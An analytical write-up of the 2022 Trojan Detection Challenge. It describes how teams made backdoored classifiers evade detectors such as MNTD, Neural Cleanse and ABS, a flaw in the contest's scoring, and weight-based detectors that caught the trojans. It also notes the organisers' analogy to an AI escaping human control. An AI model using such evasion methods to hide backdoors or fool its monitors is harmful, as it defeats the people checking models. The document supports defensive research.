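1. It divided the networks into five parts. With 200 trojaned and 200 clean networks, each part has 40 of each.
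2. It trained MNTD on four of the parts, or 320 networks, and computed the AUROC on the 80 networks in the remaining part.
3. It repeated this until each part had served once as the test set, and averaged the five AUROCs.

MNTD never scored a network it had trained on, but the same team always made both the training networks and the scored networks with the same method. MNTD could therefore learn any regular difference that the method left in the networks' outputs.

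The organisers called this a white-box setting because the detector trained on the submitted networks. The term can mislead, since MNTD used only the networks' outputs, not their weights. The detector also had far fewer examples than in the original experiments, 320 networks per round compared with 4,096, so it could have missed a weak pattern that thousands of examples would reveal.

An entry's score was the highest of the three AUROCs, and the lowest score won. For example, an entry with AUROCs of 50% for MNTD, 58% for the accuracy check and 65% for the specificity check would score 65%, so a team could not win by defeating two detectors and ignoring the third. If two teams tied, the one with the lower AUROC for MNTD ranked higher.

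### The results

The organisers entered two sets of networks of their own for comparison. One set had standard trojans. The other, the evasive baseline, consisted of networks that the organisers had fine-tuned from clean ones and kept close to them. These were the scores in the final test:

| Entry | Highest AUROC of the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Standard trojans (organisers) | 94.1% |
| Evasive baseline (organisers) | 73.9% |
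| HRI (third place) | 54.2% |
| NJUST (second place) | 52.6% |
| Di Tang (first place) | 49.3% |

At least one detector could separate standard trojans from clean networks almost perfectly, but the evasive baseline was much harder to detect. All three winning teams did far better than the baseline, with scores close to 50%.

The differences among the three teams may be noise. When a detector only guesses, the standard deviation of its AUROC over m trojaned and n clean networks is

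√((m + n + 1) / (12·m·n)).

With 200 of each, this comes to 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points. Di Tang and HRI were 4.9 points apart, a small gap when each score could easily be off by about three points. HRI and the evasive baseline were almost 20 points apart, which chance does not plausibly explain.

The contest's scoring rules also shifted the numbers slightly. If a team's networks were impossible to distinguish from clean ones, each detector's AUROC would vary randomly around 50%. The highest of three such numbers would average about 52.4% if the detectors' errors were independent, and choosing the best of five entries would lower this by around two and a half points. The two effects roughly cancel, so the team would still have scored close to 50%, and each of the top three scores is compatible with MNTD doing no better than guessing.

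Mazeika and colleagues reported that the winning methods reduced MNTD to chance level. As far as they knew, no one had completely fooled MNTD in this white-box setting before. The evasion was more complete than in the earlier experiments on MNTD-robust, which still averaged an AUROC of 89% on evasive trojans. MNTD failed in the contest even though it had examples of the trojans it was supposed to find.

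The result covers only one detector, trained on a few hundred networks, and one kind of small digit classifier. It does not cover the other two checks, because the contest's scoring had a flaw.

### The flaw in the score

The contest's scoring ignored the fact that a defender can reverse a detector whose AUROC is below 50%. It rewarded the lowest number, so an accuracy check with an AUROC of 30% looked better for the attacker than one at 50%. Two invented entries show what could go wrong:

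| | MNTD | Accuracy check | Specificity check | Contest score | Score with reversal allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry A | 50% | 51% | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Entry B | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% | 70% |

Entry B wins under the contest's rules. But a defender who reversed the accuracy check would detect entry B's trojans with an AUROC of 70%, while no detector does much better than guessing on entry A. To correct the score, the organisers would have needed to replace each fixed check's AUROC, a, with the larger of a and 100% − a before taking the maximum.

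Mazeika and colleagues acknowledged that the metric had given participants an incentive to push the two fixed checks below 50%. A team that aimed for exactly 50% risked landing a few points above it by chance, and the higher number would then have become its score. Aiming well below 50% avoided this risk.

An AUROC below 50% on the accuracy check means that the trojaned networks tended to be more accurate on clean images than the clean networks were. On the specificity check, it means that random triggers tended to leave the trojaned networks' predictions more evenly spread than those of the clean networks. Ordinary trojaned networks differ from clean ones in the opposite direction on both checks.

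A defender can exploit this difference easily only if they know its direction, which they could learn from labelled examples of the trojans. A buyer with a single suspicious network would have to treat unusually high and unusually low accuracy as equally suspicious, which works less well. Suppose that the accuracies of clean and trojaned networks follow bell curves of equal width, and that reversing the check would give an AUROC of 70%. Scoring each network by its distance from the clean average would give only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, where chance is 50%.

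MNTD did not have this problem because the server retrained it on each entry, so the finding that MNTD performed at chance still holds after the correction.

Mazeika and colleagues wrote that all the winning methods still outperformed the organisers' baseline trojans after they took the flaw into account. However, they published only the highest AUROC for each team, and the fixed checks, when reversed, could detect the submitted trojans better than chance. The top teams' true scores therefore lie somewhere in the wide range between chance and the baseline's figure. Di Tang's 49.3% is not evidence that its networks matched clean ones in accuracy or in their response to random triggers.

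In July, a participant found a loophole in the validation networks of the detection track, and *Addition to the competition rules* (mmazeika, 2022) banned features that were "clearly loopholes" from every track. One example was a counter in some networks that recorded how many batches of data a layer had processed during training. Such a counter might separate trojaned networks from clean ones, but an attacker could easily correct it. The new rule allowed any feature derived from the trained parameters, and the organisers warned that they might not anticipate every loophole. Pushing a fixed check below 50% does not appear to have broken this rule, since the teams were only minimising the score that the organisers had set.

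### Whether to run such a contest

The contest paid people to make attacks harder to detect. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledged that this raised questions about ethical disclosure and about "gain-of-function" research, a term from biology for experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities. Just as a more dangerous virus could escape from a laboratory, someone could use the contest's techniques against real systems.

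Mazeika and colleagues first replied that trojan research has a healthy back-and-forth, in which new attacks lead to defences that neutralise them. If so, a published attack is dangerous only for a while. But this depends on defenders catching up, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers write that experiments had not settled whether trojans are easy or hard to detect. Even if someone developed a detector that caught the new attack, attackers could still target any organisation that downloads models and has not adopted it.

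The contest itself partly tested this reply, because the organisers used NJUST's method to make the networks that teams had to detect in the final round.

The organizers' second reply was that they had designed the contest for researchers and provided resources for later work. These resources help defenders, who rarely have hundreds of networks to experiment on. It is less clear that they help defenders more than attackers, because an attacker could use the same evaluation code to check how evasive a network is before releasing it. The attacker would still need the skill to train such a network.

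The third reply was that the track stayed at toy scale. The submitted networks were not dangerous in themselves, since a trojaned classifier of handwritten digits is unlikely to harm anyone. The organisers said they wanted to explore whether hard-to-detect trojans were feasible, but without creating harmful ones in state-of-the-art models.

The small size of these networks limits the harm they could do, but it offers less protection against the methods, because a method that works on a five-layer digit classifier can be tried on something larger. For the contest's detection track, the organisers had already made their own trojans harder to detect in bigger networks, including vision transformers, a more modern design, trained on German traffic signs. These were still small academic models, and the contest did not include language models. The evasive track could not show whether the winning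 teams' methods would also have worked at larger scales.

Mazeika and colleagues also argued more generally that if serious, undetectable trojans are possible, it is better to know, because defenders can then learn what the risks are, who could carry out such an attack and how to reduce the danger. The argument is strongest when a defender would act on the knowledge. For instance, an organisation that learns that a common detector is easy to fool can stop relying on it and insist on knowing who trained its models, even without knowing how the evasive trojans work.

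The argument therefore supports publishing the fact that a detector failed more clearly than publishing the method that defeated it. Detector builders need evasive networks to test on, but they can use them without knowing how they were made. The contest had some means of keeping the networks separate from the methods. To win a prize, a team had to share its methods, code and models with the organisers, but the Trojan Detection Challenge's rules encouraged public release without requiring it. The paper's overview of the participants' methods covers only detectors. However, the organisers described their own approach to evasive trojans in an accompanying paper, and they invited the first-place teams to speak at a workshop and later released a recording of it.

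Secrecy would have a drawback too, because other researchers cannot check a claim that an attack is undetectable if they cannot reproduce the attack. The scoring flaw shows how easily such a claim can be overstated. One compromise would be to share the methods with researchers who build detectors and publish only the measurements. This would slow down unskilled attackers, but probably not skilled ones, who could work out the general idea from the aim of the contest.

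The contest's harms and benefits depend on how likely attackers are to use evasive trojans. Reese and colleagues reported no hidden triggers in models outside the laboratory, which makes it less likely that the contest did immediate harm. The finding also makes the benefit to today's defenders less urgent, so the case for the track depends mainly on later threats.

On their home page, the organisers describe trojans as the closest modern analogue to a future AI system that behaves well until it has enough power to escape human control, and call them a "microcosm" for studying that risk. The analogy is loose because a trojan in a digit classifier is a fixed response to a fixed pattern, which a defender can often search for by optimisation. Behaviour that depends on a long and complicated situation would be much harder to search for. Both problems still require finding hidden behaviour in a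 network that looks normal, so a contest between people who hide it and people who look for it is a reasonable way to start.

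## The same trojans against detectors they were not built for

The evasive track scored its entries with MNTD and two simple checks, not with Neural Cleanse, ABS or the detectors that teams were building for the rest of the contest. Two other parts of the contest tested these other detectors on evasive trojans. In the Detection Track, teams tried to find trojans that the organisers had planted. In the Final Round, teams ran their detectors on networks that the organisers had trojaned with one of the leading methods from the evasive track.

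Mazeika and colleagues reported these AUROCs:

| Detector | Detection Track | Final Round |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| MNTD | 63.4% | 49.8% |
| ABS | 62.9% | 49.0% |
| First place | 99.98% (Exness) | 100.00% (Di Tang and IUB, tied) |
| Third place | 99.5% (HRI) | 99.7% (Exness) |

The older detectors did poorly in both tests, while the teams' detectors were nearly perfect. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that evading existing detectors is "not a strong assurance of evasiveness against all possible detectors". The leading teams mostly got their results by analyzing the networks' weights directly.

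### The Detection Track

The organisers trained 3,000 networks and split them into training, validation and test sets of 1,000. Each set had equal numbers of networks trained on four image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes) and German traffic signs. Half the networks had trojans, with equal numbers of patch and blended triggers. For each image collection, teams had 125 trojaned and 125 clean networks with labels to learn from.

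The organisers had made these trojans resemble clean networks and respond only to the intended trigger. Every team had labelled examples of them, so Exness's score of 99.98% shows that a defender with a hundred or so examples of an evasive trojan could recognise more of the same kind. It does not show how well the detector would do on a kind missing from those examples.

The older detectors' scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because those detectors were not held out in this track. The Trojan Detection Challenge's description of its tracks mentions "extensive experiments" in which the organisers had already found that the baseline detectors did substantially worse on these trojans, and they may have refined the trojans based on those results.

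The track may also have understated how well the older detectors work on any one kind of network. The server apparently computed a single AUROC over all 1,000 test networks, which means comparing trojaned digit classifiers with clean traffic-sign classifiers. Suppose a detector scores a clean digit classifier 1 and a trojaned one 3, and a clean traffic-sign classifier 11 and a trojaned one 13. It separates trojaned from clean perfectly on each task, but it scores the trojaned digit classifier below the clean traffic-sign classifier. It therefore ranks only three of the four trojaned-clean pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 75%. Neural Cleanse partly avoids this by comparing each label with the same network's other labels. Even so, the most extreme of 100 labels will usually look more extreme than the most extreme of ten, whether or not the network has a trojan.

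### The Final Round

The Final Round used 1,000 MNIST networks of one small design, half of them trojaned. Using a single design removes the problem of comparing unlike networks, which should have helped the older detectors, but their scores fell by 13 or 14 points.

When a detector guesses at random, its AUROC on 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. The scores of MNTD and ABS were therefore indistinguishable from guessing. Neural Cleanse scored more than five standard deviations above 50%, so it detected some difference between trojaned and clean networks, but too little to be useful. If its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a user who accepted a 10% false alarm rate would catch about 18% of the trojans. At the Detection Track's AUROC of 73.7%, the user would catch 35%.

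The teams' detectors were far more accurate. Pairing each of the 500 trojaned networks with each of the 500 clean ones gives 250,000 pairs. Neural Cleanse rated the clean network more likely to be trojaned in about 99,000 of them, Exness's detector in about 750, and the two winning teams' detectors in at most a dozen or so.

Mazeika and colleagues found that all three older detectors did significantly worse here than on the organisers' own evasive trojans in the Detection Track. It is harder to say why. The result suggests that the new method hid its trojans better, but the choice of images may also have mattered. The Detection Track's figures cover four image collections, and the paper gives no separate figures for MNIST, the only collection used in the Final Round. Some collections are harder than others. On the Detection Track's labelled networks, the detector from *Solving Trojan Detection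 Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* had an AUROC of 87% on MNIST, 90% on traffic signs and 100% on both sets of CIFAR photographs.

Scores can also differ a good deal between sets that the organisers meant to be equivalent. When they had to replace the Detection Track's validation set in July 2022, MNTD's AUROC was nine points lower on the new one. In *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set* (mmazeika, 2022), the organisers attributed this to random variation in the triggers and other attack settings, which they drew from a wide range. A nine-point fall from that cause makes MNTD's fall of just under 14 points weaker evidence of the new method's strength. MNTD's final score, at chance, is still informative, and it agrees with the evasive track, where MNTD had trained on the entrants' own trojans and done no better.

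### Whose method the organisers used

The contest's documents give conflicting accounts of where the Final Round's trojans came from. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's home page, the organisers would use the method of the first-place team in the evasive track. That team was Di Tang. Mazeika and colleagues instead name NJUST, which finished second, and in one passage call its method "the winning method".

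"Winning" most likely meant any of the three prize-winning teams. Mazeika and colleagues also describe NJUST's method as one of the top three, and mmazeika (2022), in *Final Round Dataset*, told participants that the trojans came from "one of the winning teams". The organisers may have departed from the plan because the order was not yet official, though no source gives this as the reason. According to *Primary Round Concluded* (mmazeika, 2022), they were still verifying submissions on 27 October, five days before they released the Final Round networks, and they published the final leaderboards only in late November.

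Whose method supplied the trojans matters mainly because Di Tang also shared first place in the Final Round. If the trojans were Di Tang's own, the team's perfect score would show only that an attacker can recognise its own work. The organisers foresaw this problem and barred the first-place evasive team from Final Round prizes because they assumed its method would supply the trojans, although the team could still appear on the leaderboard. NeurIPS's *Descriptions of winning methods* (2022) lists talks by two first-place teams from the round, which is consistent with the tie but does not show whose method the organisers used.

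The main result holds either way. IUB also scored 100%, and Exness scored 99.7% without entering the evasive track, according to an interview Exness published, *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022).

On the NJUST reading, however, the Final Round tested only one of the three leading methods. Nobody reported how the other two would have performed against the teams' detectors, or against Neural Cleanse and ABS. The organisers also trained the Final Round networks themselves using NJUST's method, so these networks may not have had exactly the same properties as the 200 that NJUST submitted. The organisers did not report the networks' average ASR.

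### Neural Cleanse and ABS as held-out detectors

The results against Neural Cleanse and ABS are the best evidence that evasion can carry over to detectors that did not affect evasive entries' scores in the contest. Teams could not use the organisers' versions of either detector for practice. On 28 November, after the contest had ended, mmazeika (2022) wrote in *Test Leaderboards Released & Workshop Schedule* that the organisers still planned to add both to the leaderboards. The contest's website had named them as baselines from early on, so NJUST could have tested its networks against its own copies of them, though there is no sign that it did.

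The held-out detectors may still be related to the checks used in the evasive track, though. To score well, a team had to defeat the specificity check, and high specificity probably hampers trigger inversion too. Neural Cleanse and the last stage of ABS both depend on inversion, so NJUST could have weakened them without considering them, by making its trojans specific enough to pass the check.

The organisers' implementations of these detectors could also partly explain the poor scores. In October, mmazeika wrote in the *Primary Round Concluded* thread that they had rewritten Neural Cleanse for a different software library and adapted ABS, whose available code worked only for certain architectures. They had not yet asked the original developers to check either version. A faulty version would score poorly on ordinary trojans as well as evasive ones.

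A fair test would have been to run the same versions of Neural Cleanse and ABS on ordinary trojans in the same small MNIST networks, but Mazeika and colleagues do not report that comparison. Their 94.1% for standard trojans is the highest AUROC among MNTD and the two simple checks, so it doesn't cover Neural Cleanse or ABS. The Detection Track offers a little reassurance that the two detectors work, since they scored 62.9% and 73.7% there, better than a detector that did nothing. But those figures combine several architectures, and ABS may have worked on some of them and not on MNIST's. The failure of Neural Cleanse and ABS is therefore good evidence of transfer, though there is some doubt about its size.

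Evasion does not always carry over even between closely related detectors. When Xu and colleagues tested trojans tuned to fool one meta-classifier, the defender's version of MNTD sometimes detected them better than it detected ordinary ones. The tuning had moved the networks away from the features that meta-classifier relied on, but had apparently made them more unusual in other respects. Entrants to the evasive track faced a retrained MNTD, so fooling a single copy was of little use to them. That probably pushed them towards making their networks resemble clean ones more generally, which would also explain why the effect extended to ABS and Neural Cleanse.

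### Whether entrants had seen the trojans before

The organisers released the Final Round's 1,000 networks without labels and provided no training set, so a perfect detection score means more than it would if teams had trained on labelled examples of these trojans. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's track description, the organisers expected teams to use their earlier methods "without modification". In *Final Round Dataset*, mmazeika explained that the aim was to evaluate existing detectors and gauge how a change in the trojans affected them.

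The teams developed their detectors from July to October, while NJUST was working on its attack, and neither side had access to the other's work, so the detectors were not designed to counter NJUST's method in particular. This is a better result for defenders than one from a detector designed after the attack became known, which may be what Mazeika and colleagues meant when they wrote that evasive trojans "may still be beaten by developing new detectors".

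Still, the change from one test to the other was modest. The Final Round drew its triggers and target labels from the same distribution as the Detection Track, and the networks had the same design and learned the same task. Teams also had 125 labelled clean MNIST networks from the Detection Track and could add the 200 from the evasive track, since the Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ* allowed them to combine datasets. A detector that had learned the range of variation among those clean networks could flag a network with a new kind of trojan because it fell outside that range.

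Teams could also learn from the unlabelled networks. In August, a participant asked whether this was allowed in *Is training on validation set allowed (pseudo labelling)?* (pavel.pleskov, 2022), and the organisers changed the rules to permit it explicitly. The participant shares a name with Pavel Pleskov, a member of the Exness team. In pseudo-labelling, a detector scores a set of unlabelled networks, treats its most confident predictions as true labels, and trains again on the enlarged set. If the first predictions are mostly right, the detector gradually learns the features of a trojan for which it had no labelled examples. A simpler option is clustering, which groups similar networks together.

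Either technique could help a great deal when 500 of the 1,000 networks carry trojans that one attacker made in the same way, because a team would need to know little in advance. Suppose a method sorts the networks cleanly into two groups but cannot tell which group is trojaned. The Final Round allowed five submissions, and the evasive track had ranked teams by their best one. If the same rule applied here, a team could submit one ranking and then its reverse, and one of the two would score 100%. No source reports that a team did this.

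A buyer with one downloaded model cannot group it with 499 others of the same origin. The useful figure for that buyer would be the AUROC of a detector that scores each network separately, with its settings fixed before the networks arrive. Mazeika and colleagues do not distinguish teams that scored networks one at a time from teams that adapted to the whole set.

Exness's results come closest to the case that matters to a buyer. The team won the Detection Track with 99.98%, then scored 99.7% on trojans made by a method it had no part in developing. If it used the same detector in both, its score barely dropped on the new trojans. But the team told its company's interviewer that it had developed three different approaches over the contest, the last near the end, and neither the interview nor the paper specifies which it used in the Final Round. Di Tang and IUB, the two teams with perfect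 scores, had not been among the Detection Track's top three, so the published results include no earlier score to compare.

According to *Final Round Dataset* and *The Final Round has started* (mmazeika, 2022), the organisers posted the networks on 1 November and closed submissions on the evening of 4 November. That gave teams four days, which is enough to retrain a classifier on small digit networks but probably not to invent a new kind of detector.

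### A counter that gave trojans away

A detector can also succeed for reasons unrelated to trojans. The organisers added their rule against loopholes within two days of the Detection Track's opening. It banned detectors from using the leftover batch counter or differences in the Python classes of the network files.

The counter belongs to batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales the numbers passing from one layer to the next, and it isn't used to classify images. Suppose someone trains clean networks on 5,000 batches each, and makes trojaned ones by training clean networks on 2,000 more. Every trojaned network then has a count of 7,000. A program that reads only the counter would reach an AUROC of 100%, which would drop to 50% if the attacker set the counter back to 5,000.

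The program in this example detects extra training, so it would flag a clean network that had been trained for longer and miss a trojaned network trained on exactly 5,000 batches. Its perfect score depends on how one group produced its collection of networks.

The organisers retrained the validation networks, deleted teams' scores on the old set, and reopened the leaderboard on 25 July. The page for the first release, *Trojan Detection Challenge Datasets* (2022), has a warning that the loophole makes that version obsolete.

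Exempting the trained parameters from the new rule was reasonable for a contest, but incidental differences in how the networks were made can affect the parameters too. The organisers made their own trojaned networks by training clean networks further, and Mazeika and colleagues describe no matching round of training for the clean networks in the dataset. Further training changes the weights even when the data contains no trigger. A detector that reads weights could pick up that change, and under the rules this would count as a proper detection.

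One way to check would be to give some clean networks the same further training, without a trigger, and see whether the detector could still tell them apart from the trojaned ones. Neither test in the contest included such a control. The difference would matter in practice because honest users often adapt downloaded models, and a detector that had learned to recognise further training would flag most of those models as trojaned.

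The Final Round makes this explanation somewhat less likely. NJUST's method was different from the organisers', so a detector that relied on a side effect of the organisers' method should have lost accuracy when the method changed, but Exness's detector lost hardly any. However, the organisers trained both sets of networks, possibly with much of the same code, so the two sets could have shared some side effects.

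Outside researchers have had little chance to test this. In *Full dataset release after competition close* (rmb8, 2022), the organisers promised to publish the true labels of the test networks. The following February they announced the validation-phase labels on the contest's home page, but in November 2023 a user was still asking in the same thread where the labels were. A year later, *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* reported that only the training set had labels. Its 87% on MNIST therefore comes from the organisers' own trojans, and there is no comparable independent result for the Final Round's trojans.

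## Classifiers that read the weights directly

The Exness and IUB teams' detectors found almost all of the contest's evasive trojans. Both teams relied heavily on weight analysis, which classifies a network from its weights without running it on any images. MNTD uses only a network's outputs, and an attacker can make those look normal on every image that lacks the trigger. The trojan must still be in the weights, because a trojaned network and a clean one of the same design differ only in their weights.

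The difficulty is that the weights far outnumber the training examples. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the 8,000 networks in the contest's main datasets took up more than 60 gigabytes. At four bytes per weight, that is about two million weights per network on average, while the Detection Track provided only 250 labelled networks for each image collection. With so few examples, some weighted sum of the weights will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. To work on new networks, a detector has to reduce the weights to a much smaller set of useful numbers.

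### Summaries of each layer

The Exness team calculated summary statistics for the parameters of each layer, joined them into one list, and trained simple regressors (models that predict a number, here how suspicious the network is) on that list. Mazeika and colleagues do not say which statistics the team used. If it used the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of each layer's weights and of its biases, a five-layer network would be reduced to 40 numbers.

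This approach did well on the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. Mazeika and colleagues do not say how well it did on the traffic-sign networks, which were vision transformers. Exness's 99.98% in the Detection Track probably does not come from the summary statistics alone, because the team also used trigger inversion and most winning teams used different methods for different kinds of network.

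IUB trained a deep time-series classifier directly on the parameters. Such classifiers normally learn which shapes matter in a series of measurements, such as a heartbeat trace. A network's parameters also form a sequence when written out layer by layer. In an image network, the weights of one small filter usually sit next to each other in this sequence, so a classifier that looks for short patterns could detect an unusual filter wherever it occurs.

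Researchers at Indiana University Bloomington, presumably the university in the team's name, used similar methods in TrojAI. Reese and colleagues report that a TrojAI team called Perspecta-IUB calculated basic statistics for each block of weights, along with histograms of the weights and of their absolute values. For convolutional layers, the team added the largest singular values, which measure how strongly a layer can stretch its input in different directions. It then trained one of three classifiers on these features. Two of the three, InceptionTime and ROCKET, were time-series methods. InceptionTime scans a sequence with filters of several lengths at once, while ROCKET applies random filters and trains only a linear classifier on the results. The contest entry may have been different.

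TrojAI lists Di Tang and Zihao Wang, both co-authors of the contest paper, as Indiana researchers. The perfect Final Round scores of Di Tang and IUB may therefore not have come from independent groups.

### The failure of average weight size

The overall size of a network's weights is a poor clue to whether it has a trojan, even though one might expect a trojaned network to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A common measure of size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

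In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Todd Huster and colleagues averaged the norms of each network's tensors (blocks of numbers, such as the weights of one layer) for image classifiers from TrojAI's September 2022 round that used ResNet, a common design. The averages for clean and trojaned networks overlapped so much that classifying the networks by this number was 50% accurate, the same as guessing.

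Huster and colleagues then kept the norm of each tensor separate and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the full list. It classified 64% of held-out networks correctly, so the separate norms contained some information about the trojans that averaging had removed. For instance, if a trojan raised one layer's norm from 10 to 11 and lowered another's from 10 to 9, the average would not change. But 64% is too low to be useful, and the researchers had no strong explanation for why the norms should work.

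### A linear classifier on single weights

Huster and colleagues then asked whether a weighted sum of individual weights could separate clean networks from trojaned ones. Their method compares weights position by position, so the networks must have the same layers, with tensors of the same sizes. The method leaves out tensors that differ in size if there are only a few, such as those in the final layer when the networks have different numbers of classes.

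The method flattens each network into one long list of weights in a fixed order, so that, at least in principle, the 500th number is the weight of the same connection in every network.

Next, the method calculates each weight's AUROC as a detector on its own. An AUROC far below 50% is as useful as one far above it, because the classifier can give that weight a negative coefficient. The method therefore ranks the weights by how far their AUROC is from 50% and keeps the top 1,000.

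Some uninformative weights will seem to separate the two groups by chance. With 125 networks in each group, the AUROC of such a weight has a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points. If a network had a million uninformative weights, the 1,000 most extreme would be at least 12 points from 50%. With 25 networks in each group, those 1,000 would be at least 27 points away, which makes it much harder to tell real signals from noise.

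Large tensors can also crowd out small ones. Huster and colleagues give the example of a language model with 64 weights in a normalisation layer and 20 million in the table that represents its words. The 64 may be more informative, but far more of the 20 million will look informative by chance. Most versions of the detector therefore first train a separate classifier on each tensor, check it on held-out networks, and keep only the 25 best tensors. Leaving out this step lowered the AUROC from 97% to 91% on TrojAI's question-answering round.

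Two adjustments make the weights of different networks easier to compare. In most TrojAI rounds, all the networks of one architecture were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network, so the detector can subtract that reference network and keep only the changes. It can also divide each tensor by its standard deviation. Here is an invented example with three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
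|---|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned network | 0.52 | −0.20 | 0.06 |
| Change | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Change divided by its standard deviation | 0.80 | 0.00 | −1.60 |

A network that had moved twice as far in the same direction would have the same last row. Subtraction alone shifts every network by the same amount, so it doesn't affect whether a weighted sum can separate the groups. In practice, though, the AUROC fell without subtraction, from 96% to 90% on one object-detection round and from 97% to 90% on question answering.

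The last step is logistic regression. The classifier multiplies each selected weight xᵢ by a coefficient cᵢ and adds a constant b to give a score:

s = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b.

The classifier then turns the score into a probability that the network is trojaned, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 2 gives 88%, and a score of −1 gives 27%. Training fits the coefficients to the labelled networks, with a penalty that discourages fitting noise. Huster and colleagues set the strength of the penalty for each TrojAI classifier by repeatedly holding out a tenth of the labelled networks and measuring the error on that tenth.

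### Sorting away the order of hidden units

The hidden units in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with their connections to the next layer, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and training from random starting weights is equally likely to produce any of them. The 500th number in the flattened list of weights may therefore belong to one kind of unit in one network and a different kind in another.

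As an example, take a layer with two inputs and three hidden units. Networks A and B contain the same units in a different order:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0.5, −0.2 | −0.4, 0.3 |
| Second unit | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5, −0.2 |
| Third unit | −0.4, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Flattened | 0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 | −0.4, 0.3, 0.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.9 |
| Sorted | −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 |

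The flattened lists differ at every position, although the two networks would compute the same thing if their next layers matched. Sorting each list from smallest to largest makes them identical. The first position then holds the smallest weight in the tensor and the last holds the largest, whichever units they belong to. If a trojan raised the 0.9 to 1.4 in either network, the change would appear in the last position.

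Sorting also discards information. A layer whose units had the weights (0.5, 0.9), (−0.4, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.3) would give the same sorted list but compute something different. Huster and colleagues tried several ways of keeping more of the structure, such as sorting along particular dimensions or rearranging the networks to match each other before comparing them, but none reliably beat simple sorting.

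Exness's approach avoids the ordering problem without sorting, because a layer's minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation do not depend on the order of its weights. A sorted tensor does not depend on that order either, but it keeps much more detail.

### Scores on the contest networks and in TrojAI

On the contest's labelled training networks, sorting made a large difference. These AUROCs are averages over repeated trials in which Huster and colleagues held out a tenth of the networks:

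| Images | Type of network | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small convolutional network | 54% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 71% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 100% | 100% |
| German traffic signs | Vision transformer | 44% | 90% |

The organisers had started the contest networks from random weights, so weights at the same position in two networks may play different roles. Without sorting, the detector performed close to chance on the MNIST and traffic-sign networks. With sorting, it scored 87% on MNIST, well below the near-perfect scores of the leading contest teams, though those came from different test networks.

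Sorting often hurt detection on TrojAI's image and language networks, most of which were fine-tuned from shared pre-trained ones. In held-out tests on the September 2022 image round, it lowered the AUROC from 100% to 80% for ResNets and from 98% to 81% for vision transformers. Fine-tuning probably leaves most units in place, so their positions carry information that sorting destroys.

The public leaderboard gave a less clear picture. It scored detectors on separate test networks, and Huster and colleagues submitted the same method to every round, while most competitors adapted theirs:

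| TrojAI round | Task | Labelled networks | Unsorted | Sorted | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 11 | Image classification | 288 | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 52% | 53% | 93% |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 238 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 97% | 81% | 99% |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 222 | 89% | 87% | 100% |

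Sorting did no harm in Round 11, which is the same September 2022 round. The reinforcement-learning networks, which learn to act in a simulated environment, are another exception. They started from random weights, yet the unsorted detector did at least as well on them as the sorted one. Huster and colleagues do not explain this result, but it suggests that the starting point is probably not the only thing that determines whether sorting helps.

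The probabilities were less reliable than the rankings. TrojAI also measured cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and a detector that always outputs 50% gets 0.69. In round 16, the unsorted detector ranked the networks well, with an AUROC of 89%, but its cross-entropy was also 0.69.

TrojAI researchers at SRI International tried to build classifiers that ignore the order of units but can still learn from the raw weights. Reese and colleagues explain the idea with a function of three numbers. If swapping the numbers must never change the result, then, up to squared terms, the function can only have the form

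f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = a + b·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + c·(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) + d·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)².

This leaves four constants to learn, compared with 13 for an unrestricted function. The count stays at four for any number of inputs, so the classifier needs fewer examples. For whole weight matrices, where both rows and columns can change order, the researchers stacked layers built from similar sums.

On a round of networks that detect malware in PDF files, this design reached an AUROC of 80% with raw weights, while a similar classifier given histograms reached 67%. Ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights needed more memory than a 24-gigabyte graphics processor has, so the researchers tested the raw-weight version only on that round. On the September 2022 image round, the histogram version scored 68%, far below the linear classifier's 99%. The SRI classifiers also assumed that the order of the layers doesn't matter,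 and Reese and colleagues suggest that this assumption may have been too strong.

### How many labelled networks a defender needs

Although a few labelled networks were enough for some architectures, Huster and colleagues concluded that their method generally needs about 50. In round 9 of TrojAI, for example, the 210 labelled networks covered three language tasks, with three architectures for each. The method needs a separate classifier for every combination, so each classifier had about 23 networks, and many did poorly. When Huster and colleagues added the networks from the round's test set, which was three times larger, every classifier reached an AUROC of at least 60%, and the average was 77%.

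A defender can train fifty small image classifiers, half of them trojaned, with little compute. Training fifty copies of a large language model would take far more, and TrojAI supplied only 12.

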